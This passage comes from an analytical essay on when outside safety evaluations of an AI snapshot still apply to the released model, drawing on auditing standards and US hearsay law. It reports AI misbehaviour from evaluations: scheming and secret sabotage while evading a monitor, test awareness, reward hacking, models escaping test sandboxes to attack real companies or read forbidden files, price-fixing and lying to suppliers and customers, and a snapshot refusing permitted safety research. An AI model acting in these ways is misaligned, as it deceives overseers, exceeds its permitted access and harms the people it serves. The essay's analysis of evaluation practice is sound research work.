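If the test closely resembles the training examples, a narrow repair will usually pass too. With *q* at 0.9, confidence rises only from 70% to 72%. If the developer never trained on anything like the test, *q* might be 0.2, and confidence rises to 92%. Anthropic's audit presumably falls between these two cases, because only a few of its prompts went into training. The numbers are invented, but they show why rerunning Apollo's scenarios would have been quite informative even after the audit.

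A favorable finding has a different weakness because later training can make it untrue. If Apollo had found no scheming, the result would have been accurate for the snapshot but not necessarily for the released version. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so a developer who wants to rely on a favorable finding has to account for all later training, including training unrelated to safety.

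Further training tends to add abilities, so a finding that the snapshot could do something usually holds for the released version, but a finding that it couldn't often doesn't. Anthropic's practice of counting scores from any snapshot is therefore cautious. With Opus 4, some snapshots did better on weapons-related tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests.

Using the worst behaviour of any snapshot works less well for propensities. Anthropic's earliest Opus 4 snapshots were often incoherent. They played characters with many different goals, and some claimed to want to end human civilisation. If every model were judged by its worst snapshot, almost all would look dangerous, and readers would learn little about the released versions.

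Apollo's report contained bad news, that the snapshot schemed frequently, and good news, that it was weak at sabotaging other AI models. Later training might have reversed that weakness. Anthropic tested something similar on the final model by asking Opus 4 to complete an ordinary task and secretly carry out a harmful one while another model monitored it for suspicious behaviour. Opus 4 never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning, and succeeded in 19% of attempts when the monitor couldn't. The figures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 were 12% and 25% respectively. The good news therefore has follow-up evidence too, although it also comes from the developer.

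### METR's week with an earlier GPT-4.5

METR's test of GPT-4.5 is an easier case for reuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), METR had an earlier checkpoint for seven days. It ran quick experiments on its tasks in general autonomy and AI research, using a harness suited to another model, OpenAI's o1. It estimated a time horizon of around 30 minutes, meaning the model could complete tasks of about that length half the time. OpenAI also gave METR some of its internal results and helped interpret them. METR's own results seemed to agree with these, putting the model between GPT-4o and o1.

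This finding suggests that the model adds little danger beyond what o1 already posed. Later training could have changed that, but GPT-4.5 scored below a model that OpenAI had already released, so a modest improvement after METR's week of testing wouldn't have altered the conclusion. OpenAI also ran its automated dangerous-capability tests throughout training, on early versions of the finished model, and again on the model it launched. METR's estimate probably still held if those scores stayed roughly level between its checkpoint and the launch, but probably not if they rose sharply.

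OpenAI ran the last set of tests itself, so the evidence linking METR's checkpoint to the released model again comes from the developer. Later tests also could not correct weaknesses in the original week of testing. The harness was built around o1 and may not have drawn out everything GPT-4.5 could do, and OpenAI itself describes its capability results as lower bounds.

### UK AISI's study of a Claude Opus 4.5 snapshot

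In the Opus 4 case, the outside finding was bad, and the developer had to show that the model had improved. UK AISI's finding for a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, was good. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether this snapshot, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 would sabotage AI safety research.

Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. Sonnet 4.5 ran the simulation, playing the human users and making up the output of the tools. The scenarios varied in four ways:

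- the purpose of the research, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves or making them better at maths
- the task itself, such as writing training data or summarising experiments
- whether the research would change the tested model or a different one
- whether the model worked alone or with a user

Every scenario gave the model a way to do the job badly on purpose. An automated grader flagged a small share of the conversations as sabotage. Human reviewers read a subset of those and judged them all false alarms, mostly because the model had a reasonable justification for a weaker choice. Souly and colleagues therefore report no sabotage by any of the four models.

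The Opus 4.5 snapshot refused much of the work, especially research on reducing models' autonomy or research that would feed into its own training. Outside the experiment, it also refused to help a researcher change transcripts so that models would report being in real use during a test, even with a written explanation of why the work mattered. Sonnet 4.5 declined the same request at first but agreed once it had the explanation.

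These refusals are relevant to reuse, although the study doesn't treat them that way. A model can't sabotage a task it declines. If Anthropic later trained the model to refuse less, the released version would attempt tasks that the snapshot refused, and the study would be weaker evidence of how it behaves on them. The simulation reduces this problem by rewinding after many refusals and trying a different approach, but probably doesn't remove it.

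Souly and colleagues chose some research topics to provoke unusual behaviour, basing those choices partly on conversations with a checkpoint even earlier than the snapshot they tested. The most provocative topics for that checkpoint may not be the most provocative for the model Anthropic released.

The authors make no claim about the released model and describe their results as "initial evidence" about the snapshot. They warn that a model might sabotage research only when confident of getting away with it, and that they tried a limited set of scenarios and looked at only one route to harm. They also warn that evaluation awareness makes the results harder to interpret, since the snapshot mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it reasoned first. They don't discuss the gap between the snapshot and the release as a limitation.

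The only direct comparison between the two versions is in a note to a chart. For one test of whether models can tell evaluations from real use, the authors ran the released Opus 4.5 because of "availability issues" with the snapshot. They considered this acceptable because the two versions had produced very similar results on related measures. This is useful evidence about the ability to recognise a test, but two versions could match on that and still differ in how often they refuse or deceive. Availability is also a practical difficulty, because if a developer withdraws a snapshot, nobody outside the company can still compare it with its successor.

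The gap was probably small. According to miclchen's compilation, UK AISI's eight days of testing began on 13 November 2025, eleven days before the release. If the study came from that round of testing, only a few days were left for further changes, unless the snapshot was already old when the institute received it. So the result is decent evidence about the released model, but relying on it means assuming that little changed in those days. Anthropic could confirm that assumption, but UK AISI may not be able to.

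### The developers' reply

Testing snapshots finds problems while there is still time to fix them, so developers have a good answer to the complaint that outsiders test the wrong version. With Opus 4, for example, Anthropic found the missing dataset because it was testing unfinished versions, and the final model complied with harmful system prompts far less often as a result. In child-safety tests, its staff noticed that an early version gave overly detailed answers before it understood what the user wanted, and they improved this in later snapshots. If outside evaluators saw only the finished model and found a problem, the developer would have to delay the release or publish the findings alongside it.

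OpenAI makes a related point in its account of METR's work on GPT-4.5. It says that outsiders can give only limited assurances from capability tests that begin after training ends, and that stronger assurances may require testing during development. By this argument, evaluators should see more snapshots than they do now.

All of this is a case for testing snapshots. It doesn't show that the results apply to the released version, and in one respect it makes that harder, since the better snapshot testing works, the more the developer will change afterwards. (Apollo's findings would have applied very well to the released Opus 4 if Anthropic had ignored them.)

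Eleos's approach seems like the sensible compromise. An evaluator can do the long assessment on a snapshot, while its findings can still influence training, and then do a short check on the final version. The developer would have to stop changing the model a few days before release and give the evaluator access again. This looks feasible at least some of the time. Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic asked its employees to spend at least an hour each looking for surprising behaviour in roughly the final version, and collected more than 100 formal reports. Anthropic could probably have given Apollo access to that version too.

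### Who says which version they tested

The Future of Life Institute compared the published safety documents of eight developers. It records that the final rounds of safety evaluation used the released version for four of them: Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5), OpenAI (GPT-5), xAI (Grok-4) and Z.ai (GLM-4.6). It has no such entry for Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, though these companies may have tested the released version without saying so. The entries appear under biological and chemical risk, so they may not cover every kind of test.

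The comparison also doesn't record which version outside evaluators had, and it can differ from the one the developer tested. Anthropic is among the four because of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but UK AISI received "an early snapshot" of that model a week before its launch. A developer can truthfully say that its final tests used the released version even when the independent tests didn't.

Other recent models followed a similar pattern. The dates below come from the compilation by miclchen, who warns that the checkpoints could differ meaningfully from the released versions.

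| Model | Outside evaluator | Version tested | Access or testing began | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR | A first checkpoint, four weeks ahead | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | An early snapshot | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | A pre-release snapshot | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Two checkpoints | 24 and 26 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 |
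| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints | 2 April 2026 | April 2026 |

Descriptions like "early snapshot" are accurate but not very informative. Someone who wants to reuse the result needs the version's exact name, the date the developer saved it, and some account of later training. The developer has this information and could give the main facts in a sentence or two beside each outside result.

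Disclosure had become somewhat more systematic by the second half of 2026. In the July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that all results come from the final snapshot with its safeguards on, unless it specifies otherwise. The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards, has a similar rule about final snapshots and notes which of the two models each test used. However, Anthropic says that outside evaluators test "different iterations of the model", for example with and without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

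Anthropic reports two outside results near the start of the September card. METR's results matched Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research was low. Another outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach, which Anthropic rated as low severity. This incident shows that Anthropic's training can produce a model that does this, whichever version the tester had. METR's result is harder to apply to the released model, because a reader first has to find out which version METR tested and what Anthropic changed before the release.

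## When the original evaluator can no longer be asked

METR is still in business, so readers can ask it which version of Mythos 5.1 it tested. Once an evaluator has closed, readers have only its written records. An evaluator can also become unavailable while still in business, and the reason it is unavailable affects how much trust the old result deserves.

### Why the evaluator is unavailable

If an evaluator closes because its funding ran out, its results are as sound as they were before, but nobody can now clear up whatever its reports left vague. If it closed because someone caught it hiding or inventing results, every earlier report needs rechecking, including those nobody has complained about.

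An evaluator that loses access to new versions can still explain what it did with the old ones. For example, UK AISI didn't receive Mythos 5.1 before its release, but its staff can answer questions about earlier Claude models if their agreements with Anthropic allow it. The reason access ended also matters. If a developer tends to drop evaluators who criticise it, the evaluators it still cites are a selected group, and their favourable findings are weaker evidence than they seem.

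Lack of time usually narrows a result without making it wrong. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 and looked mainly at whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. In the summary Anthropic published, the institute states that it tested no other route to harm. The finding is usable within that limit.

If an evaluator has a conflict of interest, it matters when the conflict began. If a developer buys a stake in an evaluator in June, the evaluator's test from March was still independent, unless the two were already negotiating. A successor should recheck the judgement calls first, such as which runs to discard, because an evaluator with a conflict of interest could bias those without making an obvious error.

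Sometimes the developer suspends all outside testing, or an evaluator finishes its work but declines to reach a conclusion. Both happened with Anthropic's models in 2026.

### The halt in Anthropic's external cyber testing

On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cyber evaluations, found some in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. Someone had mistakenly left internet access open in a third-party test environment, and Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model had got into real computer systems. The earliest incident dated from April. In one case, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a domain name with a fictional target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies*.

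Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped its own tests of unreleased models only briefly. Outside tests stopped for longer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, says that external cyber evaluations have resumed but doesn't give the day, so they were paused for at most 39 days.

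Anthropic published a system card at each end of this period. The Opus 5 card, dated 24 July, the day after the halt, still contains outside results. UK AISI had tested early checkpoints of the model on three "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish, with 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic reports that the model completed an attack on an ordinary company network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a similar network with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any previous model. It didn't complete the third, an industrial control system, which only Mythos Preview had completed.

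The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September. In its section on cyber capability, Anthropic reports four benchmarks. They do not include UK AISI's ranges or CyScenarioBench, a multi-stage attack test from the security company Irregular that Anthropic had run for the July card. The halt may explain some of these omissions, but UK AISI's lack of access before release would be enough to explain the missing ranges.

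Outside researchers wrote one of the four benchmarks and led the writing of another, but Anthropic ran the tests itself. In the ExploitGym benchmark, an AI judge decides whether an attack used the intended flaw, and Anthropic notes that the judge is always the model being tested. A developer can therefore still use outside tasks without outside evaluators, but the scoring may no longer be independent.

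The four benchmarks are also a poor substitute for the ranges. In Anthropic's July tests, Opus 5 built a working attack on the Firefox browser in 52% of trials and Mythos 5 in 88%, but UK AISI found the two models similarly capable on its ranges. Both results may be right, because UK AISI used different tasks and had an earlier snapshot of Opus 5. Still, nobody could have predicted the range results from the Firefox scores, and the same may be true of Mythos 5.1.

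UK AISI's finding that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly defended networks very probably still holds for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reports raised the Firefox score to 98%. The finding that Mythos 5 got no further than step 21 of 23 on the defended network is almost no evidence of where Mythos 5.1 would stop.

Anthropic relied on results from an earlier model for Fable 5.1, which shares its weights with Mythos 5.1. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as a cyber risk, the older Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. The filter fired consistently in the cyber tests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on such tasks and referred readers to the Opus 4.8 results. This is reasonable for requests that the filter catches, but an attacker who gets past it can use the abilities of Mythos 5.1. The argument for reuse therefore depends entirely on the safeguards,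 and Anthropic describes getting past them as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

The halt also affects results from before July. A fault in a test environment casts doubt on everything the evaluator measured there, because scores could be too high or too low. A model with accidental internet access might find help online. If the intended target was offline, a failure shows only that the task was impossible. Anthropic now asks partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable, partly because models that face an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it.

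Its other new conditions make old and new results harder to compare. Prompts must state which targets and actions are allowed, the test environment has no internet access by default, and a monitor ends any run that goes out of bounds. These rules could make a model score lower in October than in May even if it is no less capable.

### What Apollo declined to conclude about Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo's preliminary tests of Opus 4.6 found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo therefore thought it needed lengthy new experiments, and it gave no formal assessment without them. According to a summary that Apollo co-wrote and Anthropic published in the system card, the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

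This is stricter than it might seem, since Apollo could have reported that it looked and found nothing serious. But that would have been worth little, for the same reason that a narrow repair can pass a test resembling its training examples. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and an aligned model always passes. If a misaligned model that doesn't recognise the test would pass 40% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 4%. If it recognises the test and therefore passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.5%. (These numbers are invented too.)

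The refusal still suggests that Apollo's existing scenarios had stopped working on this model, so a clean result from them on a later Claude model would be suspect until someone had checked for evaluation awareness. It also makes Apollo's other reports a little more credible, because an evaluator willing to publish "we can't tell" is less likely to have overstated its evidence elsewhere.

UK AISI did reach a limited conclusion about the same model. It found no sabotage of safety research, and the model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of two earlier models. Yet when asked directly which of two conversations was a test, the model chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model. UK AISI's low figure is hard to reconcile with Apollo's report that the model frequently remarked on testing. Differences in the scenarios,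 checkpoints or counting methods could explain the discrepancy, and a successor would need transcripts from both groups to find out which.

UK AISI later confirmed to Anthropic that its conclusions about the snapshot appeared to hold for the final model too. Apollo's work on Opus 4 had no such follow-up check. UK AISI could do one because it was still available and willing to look again.

These differences can disappear when someone summarises the evidence. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, METR (2026) quotes the company's claim that its assessment found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals, which lists "external testing" among its sources. UK AISI's result can slightly support that claim, but on Apollo's own terms, Apollo's testing can't. Someone who relied on the claim a year later could easily count both as support.

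### The record a successor needs

A successor can take over an evaluation only if enough of the record survives. Each part of it has a different use.

| What must survive | What it allows a successor to do |
|---|---|
| Exact version and configuration | Work out what the result is about, and set up a comparable test |
| Tasks | See which abilities the test exercised, and run it again |
| Scoring rules | Tell whether a pass now means the same as a pass then |
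| Raw transcripts | Score the runs again, and look for problems that nobody was looking for |
| Excluded runs | Check whether the evaluator had good reasons for dropping them |
| Stated limits | Avoid claiming more than the evaluator did |
| Access to the old weights | Find out whether a new result differs because of the model or because of the test |

Small configuration details can matter. When Anthropic ran the ExploitBench benchmark on Opus 5, it raised the time limit per attempt from 5 hours to 12 so that attempts would reach the turn limit first, and it recorded the change in the system card. A successor who didn't know about the change might use the original limit, cut off some slow attempts, and conclude that a later model was worse. Anthropic also named the nine CyScenarioBench challenges it had used, so another team with access to the benchmark could run the same ones.

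When a success is ambiguous, the result depends on the scoring rules and on which runs were excluded. METR's corrected estimate for GPT-5.4 is 6 hours, which leaves out reward-hacked successes. Someone who inherited only that estimate, without a list of those successes, couldn't tell whether a new model's 8 hours was an improvement.

Transcripts are probably the most valuable part, because people can use them to investigate questions that the evaluator never considered. Anthropic found out in July about an incident from April only because the transcripts still existed. Andon Labs ran Opus 4.6 through Vending-Bench 2, a simulated year of running a vending machine business, mainly to measure capability. The model made record profits, but the transcripts showed that it had also fixed prices with competitors, lied to suppliers, and told a customer that it would refund her $3.50 and then decided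 not to.

A successor evaluator that has the old weights, tasks and configuration can generate new transcripts to replace missing ones. With transcripts and scoring rules but no weights, it can check the old scores but can't try a different prompt. If only the published summary survives, it has to take the result on trust, and the stated limits become the most important part of the summary.

### What published reports usually leave out

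STREAM, one of several proposed standards for reporting evaluations, dates from 2025 and covers chemical and biological tests. Under it, a report should explain, among other things, how the test relates to a real threat, how the testers graded answers, how they drew out the model's best performance, and how humans do on the same tasks. A reader could use these details to judge an old result. But according to a comparison in *Evaluation Cards*, the log of each run, with its prompts, answers, scores and settings, is outside STREAM's scope. A report could therefore follow the standard closely without giving a later evaluator the answers needed to rescore the test.

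*Evaluation Cards* also measured what public reports contain, using a database of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. The researchers grouped these into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, and checked each for the few settings needed to repeat the test. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of the combinations, and the maximum length of the model's answers was missing from 95.6%. In tests of agents, which take many steps and use tools, a larger budget can turn a failure into a success, but every report on these tests lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

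In 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both outside evaluators and developers had reported on, the outside evaluators supplied on average only 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers supplied none.

If the original evaluator disappears, there is usually no other result to compare either, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold ignores chance variation, so some of these differences may mean little. Even so, it would not be unusual for a successor to get a different score from the original evaluator, and without the original settings it would have no way to explain the difference.

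These figures come from public leaderboards and reports, most of which cover general ability. An evaluator's private files may be much better, which is a reason to find out who will keep the files from safety tests.

### How auditors take over from each other

In financial auditing, International Standard on Auditing 510 covers a new auditor's first year with a client, when the accounts start from balances that another auditor checked. The new auditor has to get its own evidence that those opening balances are right. Some of this evidence may come from the previous auditor's working papers, though their value depends on that auditor's competence and independence. If the new auditor can't get enough evidence, it has to say so in its opinion.

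The standard distinguishes balances that later events can confirm from those they can't. If customers pay their bills this year, that is some evidence that they owed the money at the end of last year. Counting the stock in a warehouse this December gives little evidence of what was there the December before. Old AI results differ in the same way. If a stronger successor model also fails the original tasks, the old failure was probably genuine. But nobody can now measure how often a retired snapshot lied to its users without the weights or the transcripts.

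In the United States, the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies, has a standard for when a company changes auditors, AS 2610. Before finally accepting the client, the new auditor must ask the previous one about management's integrity, any disagreements with management, and why the client is changing auditors. The previous auditor needs the client's permission to answer, and if the client refuses, the new auditor must consider what the refusal implies. AI developers could easily adopt this practice by releasing a former evaluator from its confidentiality agreement so that it can talk to the next one.

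AS 2610 also forbids the new auditor to cite the previous auditor's work as part of the basis for its own opinion. The new auditor can read the previous auditor's working papers and do less work as a result, but its conclusion must be entirely its own. A system card does roughly what this rule forbids when it cites an outside evaluation of an earlier version to support claims about the new one.

All of this assumes that the old auditor still exists. In March 2002, US prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, with obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. A jury convicted it in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. (The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.) When a company republishes old accounts beside new ones, the earlier auditor normally checks whether anything has come to light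 that would change its report, then reissues it. Andersen could no longer do that for many of its former clients.

The Securities and Exchange Commission let a company file a copy of Andersen's old report if the company had made reasonable efforts to get it reissued. The copy had to carry a prominent notice that it was a copy and that Andersen had not reissued it. A company could also sell new shares without Andersen's written consent to the use of the report, but it had to tell investors how the missing consent limited their ability to recover losses from Andersen.

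This was a generous concession to companies that had done nothing wrong, but it was also narrow. The old report could support only the accounts that Andersen had actually audited. For the next year's accounts, the company needed a new auditor. If it later had to correct the old figures, a new auditor had to examine the corrections. The equivalent for AI would be to let a developer go on citing a defunct evaluator's report on version A, with a notice that nobody has updated it, and to require separate evidence for version B. (The EU's Code of Practice deals with a different problem, a developer that can't find any suitable evaluator.)

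### Preparing for the evaluator's absence

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to solve afterwards. One option is escrow, in which the evaluator deposits its tasks, scoring rules and transcripts with a third party that releases them if the evaluator closes. The main drawback is the risk of leaks. Irregular keeps the CyScenarioBench tasks private so that they don't end up in training data, and every extra copy makes a leak more likely. A deposit of biological tests could be dangerous in itself. A harness that nobody has run for two years may also need repairs before it works.

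The old weights are harder to deposit, because a developer won't want a second copy outside its control. It could instead promise to keep each evaluated version and let a qualified successor to the evaluator query it on request. The developer would then have to pay for storage and keep the old model compatible with its current systems.

Written permission to reuse results is easier to arrange. After Andon Labs finished its vending machine tests, it briefly showed Anthropic the transcripts, on condition that the company use them only to diagnose the worrying behaviour. That was a reasonable way to protect a commercial benchmark, but a later evaluator who wanted to read the same transcripts would have to negotiate with Andon again, and couldn't if Andon had closed. An agreement made at the start could name who may see the records later and which kinds of claim the results may support. Some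 evaluators would hesitate to sign such an agreement because their names could be attached to models they had never seen, though an expiry date would help.

A more ambitious remedy is to place outside evaluators inside the company. METR's six people with near-employee access at Anthropic could in principle follow a model from one version to the next, see what changed in training, and say whether an old finding still applies. This would avoid much of the investigation described above.

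An embedded team of six people can't examine everything, and the developer can withdraw its access. People who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to see things as the company does. US law addresses a similar risk in auditing by requiring the lead partner to leave a client's audit after five years. But people who rotate out take unwritten knowledge with them. An embedded team therefore needs to keep transcripts, scoring rules and lists of excluded runs as carefully as any outside evaluator, and to store a copy somewhere it can still reach after its access ends.

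## Whether the evaluator had reason to look for the same problem

Even complete records do not establish whether the evaluator was looking for the problem that now matters. If nobody had read the transcripts of Andon Labs' vending machine test, for example, the report would have shown record profits and no dishonesty, and a later reader could have mistaken that for evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was honest.

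An evaluator who strongly wants to know whether a model can break into networks will give it more attempts and a larger budget, read the failed runs, and follow up on anything odd. An evaluator with only a passing interest will run the standard tasks once and move on. Both may truthfully report that they found nothing. A reader can therefore rely on the old result only if the evaluator had about as much reason to find the problem as someone testing the present claim would have.

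### How US courts treat testimony from an earlier hearing

The clearest existing test of this kind comes from American courts. When a witness testifies at one hearing and then dies or refuses to testify at the next, one side may want to use the transcript. The hearsay rule would normally exclude it because the other side can no longer question the witness.

As an exception, *Rule 804*(b)(1) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a court admit the transcript if the party it would now hurt had "an opportunity and similar motive" to question the witness at the earlier hearing. In a civil case, it is enough that a "predecessor in interest", roughly an earlier party with the same stake in the matter, had that opportunity and motive.

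Older courts had required the two hearings to concern the same issues. The committee that drafted the modern rule explained that this requirement was only meant to ensure that the earlier questioning was equivalent to what a lawyer would do now. Since the issues mattered only through their effect on motive, the committee preferred to test for motive directly. It considered live testimony best, but thought a transcript that meets the standard was better than losing the evidence.

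A party can't use the exception if it wrongfully caused the witness's absence to prevent the testimony. By the same reasoning, a developer that cut off an evaluator to avoid follow-up questions shouldn't be able to keep citing the evaluator's old report as if the evaluator had closed.

### Salerno and DiNapoli

The leading cases on similar motive came from one prosecution. In the early 1980s, a "Club" of six concrete companies, directed by organised crime figures, rigged the bids for nearly every large high-rise in Manhattan. A grand jury, which decides whether there is enough evidence to bring charges, indicted the suspects in March 1986 and then kept investigating. Later that year it heard from two owners of another company, Frederick DeMatteis and Pasquale Bruno, who both denied knowing of any such scheme.

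The prosecutor clearly didn't believe DeMatteis and Bruno and asked each a few hostile questions. But the government had evidence from wiretaps and secret informants that contradicted the two men, and the prosecutor revealed almost none of it. At the trial, the defendants called DeMatteis and Bruno, who invoked their right not to incriminate themselves, so the defendants offered the grand jury transcripts instead.

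An appeals panel ruled that fairness required the trial judge to admit the transcripts, whatever the prosecutor's motive had been. The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *United States v. Salerno* (1992), holding that judges can't waive the similar-motive requirement for the sake of "adversarial fairness". The lower court therefore had to decide whether the motives were similar.

A Second Circuit panel decided that the prosecutors had similar motives for questioning the witnesses in both proceedings, but the full court reheard the question and disagreed in *United States v. DiNapoli* (1993). It held that being on the same side of the same issue isn't enough. The questioner must also have had an interest "of substantially similar intensity" in winning it. Someone who disputes a fact in a case about a small sum may not dispute it very thoroughly, and courts don't always hold that person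 to the outcome when a large sum later depends on the same fact.

The court compares the two interests by looking at what was at stake in each proceeding and how much proof each required. It gives less weight to the questions the lawyer asked and those the lawyer could have asked but didn't.

The court thought the prosecutor obviously had nothing to gain by proving that the Club existed. The grand jury had already indicted the defendants, which required only probable cause, and had told the prosecutor that it doubted Bruno's honesty. The hostile questions didn't show otherwise, because a prosecutor might ask them for other reasons, such as letting a witness add to a lie before a perjury charge.

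The court declined to say that prosecutors always or never have a similar motive before a grand jury. The First Circuit, another federal appeals court, has observed that the government often wants neither to discredit a grand jury witness nor to vouch for him (quoted in the treatise chapter *§ 34.03 Former Testimony*). It may want only one small piece of evidence for a continuing investigation.

Three of the Second Circuit's judges dissented. Judge Pratt complained that the majority had in practice changed "similar motive" to "same motive". He objected that trial judges would now have to find out what a prosecutor had been thinking on two occasions, and that the majority had simply accepted the prosecutor's later account. He preferred to rely on what the prosecutor did at the time, which in his view was to question both men vigorously about the Club.

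### Where the comparison with courts fails

In court, the witness supplies the information and a lawyer tests it. An AI evaluator does both jobs, questioning the model and then writing the report that people later cite, usually without anyone having cross-examined the evaluator. So the evaluator must have had both a strong motive to question the model and the freedom to report what it found. That freedom depends partly on the evaluator's independence.

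The rule also rests on an idea of fairness that doesn't apply to safety evaluations. The drafting committee saw nothing unfair in holding a party to its own earlier decision not to press a witness. But the people a dangerous model would harm didn't choose its evaluator or decide how hard the evaluator should look, so there is no similar reason to hold them to the evaluator's choices. The argument from reliability does apply, because if the evaluator had a similar motive, its search was probably similar to the one somebody would make today.

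A judge also has to either admit the transcript or exclude it, while readers of a safety argument can give an old result less weight. But they should still ask about the evaluator's motive, even if the evaluator has closed and no other outside evidence exists. The defendants in *Salerno* still had to show similar motive when a witness was unavailable, and it is hard to see why a developer should be excused because an evaluator is gone.

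### Four questions about the evaluator's motive

With those adjustments, the legal test becomes four questions about an old evaluation:

1. Was the evaluator testing for the problem that is now at issue?
2. Was it trying to find the problem, trying to show that the problem was absent, or doing neither?
3. How much depended on the answer at the time?
4. Did it have a real opportunity to search?

As the drafting committee recognised, the old issue doesn't have to be identical to the new one if it would have led to much the same search. An evaluator hunting for reward hacking would have read the transcripts closely, and would probably have noticed if the model was also lying about its work. But UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 for sabotage of AI safety research, so its results are weak evidence about whether the model would sabotage a bank's accounting software.

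Two evaluators can examine the same filter with opposite aims. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes adversarial testers as people who actively look for ways to break safety measures instead of verifying that the measures exist. An evaluator hired to confirm that a filter is switched on, who reports that it is, hasn't shown that it is hard to get past. Many evaluators take neither side. A research group may only want an accurate estimate of a model's ability, which gives it good reason to measure average performance but little reason to look for rare failures.

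The third question is mostly about what would have happened if the evaluator had found the problem. Apollo's tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4 could affect whether Anthropic released the model, and Apollo did advise against deploying it. But if a developer has already decided to apply its strictest safeguards, a finding that the model is dangerous may change nothing, and the evaluator then has little reason to keep looking.

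The required standard of proof matters too. METR's quick experiments were sensible for GPT-4.5, which looked weaker than o1, but they would be too little to support a precise claim about what the model can't do. France's AI evaluation institute, in advice summarised by UK AISI, tells evaluators with limited resources to start by working out which results matter for a decision. This is good advice, but it means that a fault that didn't affect any decision that year probably got little attention.

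The fourth question covers the evaluator's time, budget, access to the model and permission to run unpleasant tests. An evaluator can also hold back its best methods. If it expects the developer to see every transcript, it may save its newest attack for later, and a clean result is then weaker evidence about the model than the evaluator's reputation would suggest.

Discounting an old evaluation just because someone can now think of a test it left out would be unfair. The Second Circuit noted that later lawyers can nearly always suggest questions that nobody asked, so it treated unasked questions as only one factor in judging motive. It also corrected one of its own earlier decisions, which had confused a lack of motive with a poor chance of success. The prosecutor in that case badly wanted to disprove a witness's story but had little hope of getting the witness to retract it. Similarly, an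 evaluator who skipped an attack because it looked hopeless may have had plenty of motive to find the problem, in which case the missing attack is a gap in coverage.

If the evaluator is gone, nobody can ask what it intended, so Judge Pratt's approach becomes the practical one. The contract, test plan, budget and number of attempts are evidence of how hard the evaluator was looking. A developer's later statement that "we commissioned this test to look for exactly that problem" is much weaker evidence, because by then the developer has a strong interest in its being true.

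Evaluators can make this easier by writing down their purpose in advance. Canada's AI safety institute says evaluators should state the intent of an evaluation clearly. Brundage and colleagues suggest pre-registration, in which the evaluator records its questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results.

### A comparison test that becomes proof of absence

Suppose a bank wants to choose one of four AI models for its IT department and hires an evaluator to rank them on 60 tasks. To keep the comparison fair, the evaluator uses the same harness for every model and allows one attempt per task. Five of the tasks involve breaking into a test network without help. Model A solves none of these and comes third overall. A year later, the evaluator has closed, and A's developer cites the report as evidence that A, and therefore its successor B, can't break into networks.

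The issue is partly the same, since five of the 60 tasks were about intrusion. But the bank wanted a ranking, so the evaluator had no reason to prefer finding that a model could hack or that it couldn't. If A had a hidden hacking ability, the bank would have lost almost nothing by missing it, and one extra success might not even have changed the ranking.

The evaluation was a poor opportunity to find the problem because the bank was paying for a ranking, and a fair ranking requires testing every model under the same conditions. Tuning the harness to suit A would have made the ranking unfair, but a claim that A didn't have the problem would require testing A under the conditions most likely to reveal it.

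The number of attempts alone is enough to make the developer's claim weak. Suppose A could in fact complete this kind of task in one attempt out of ten. The chance that it would fail all five single attempts is:

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

So the clean result was more likely than not even if A had the ability. An evaluator looking for intrusion might have given A ten attempts at each task, and the chance of failing all fifty would have been about 0.5%. (This treats the attempts as independent. In practice, a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, so fifty attempts at five tasks would be less conclusive than that.)

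The report still shows that A did worse overall than two other models under equal conditions. If a determined evaluator later showed that those two models couldn't break into networks either, that would be some reason to doubt that A could, although a model can be worse overall and better at hacking. A weak motive mostly undermines findings that something is absent, so if A had succeeded at one of the five tasks, the evaluator's motive would hardly matter, provided someone had checked that the success was genuine.

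### Independence is a separate matter

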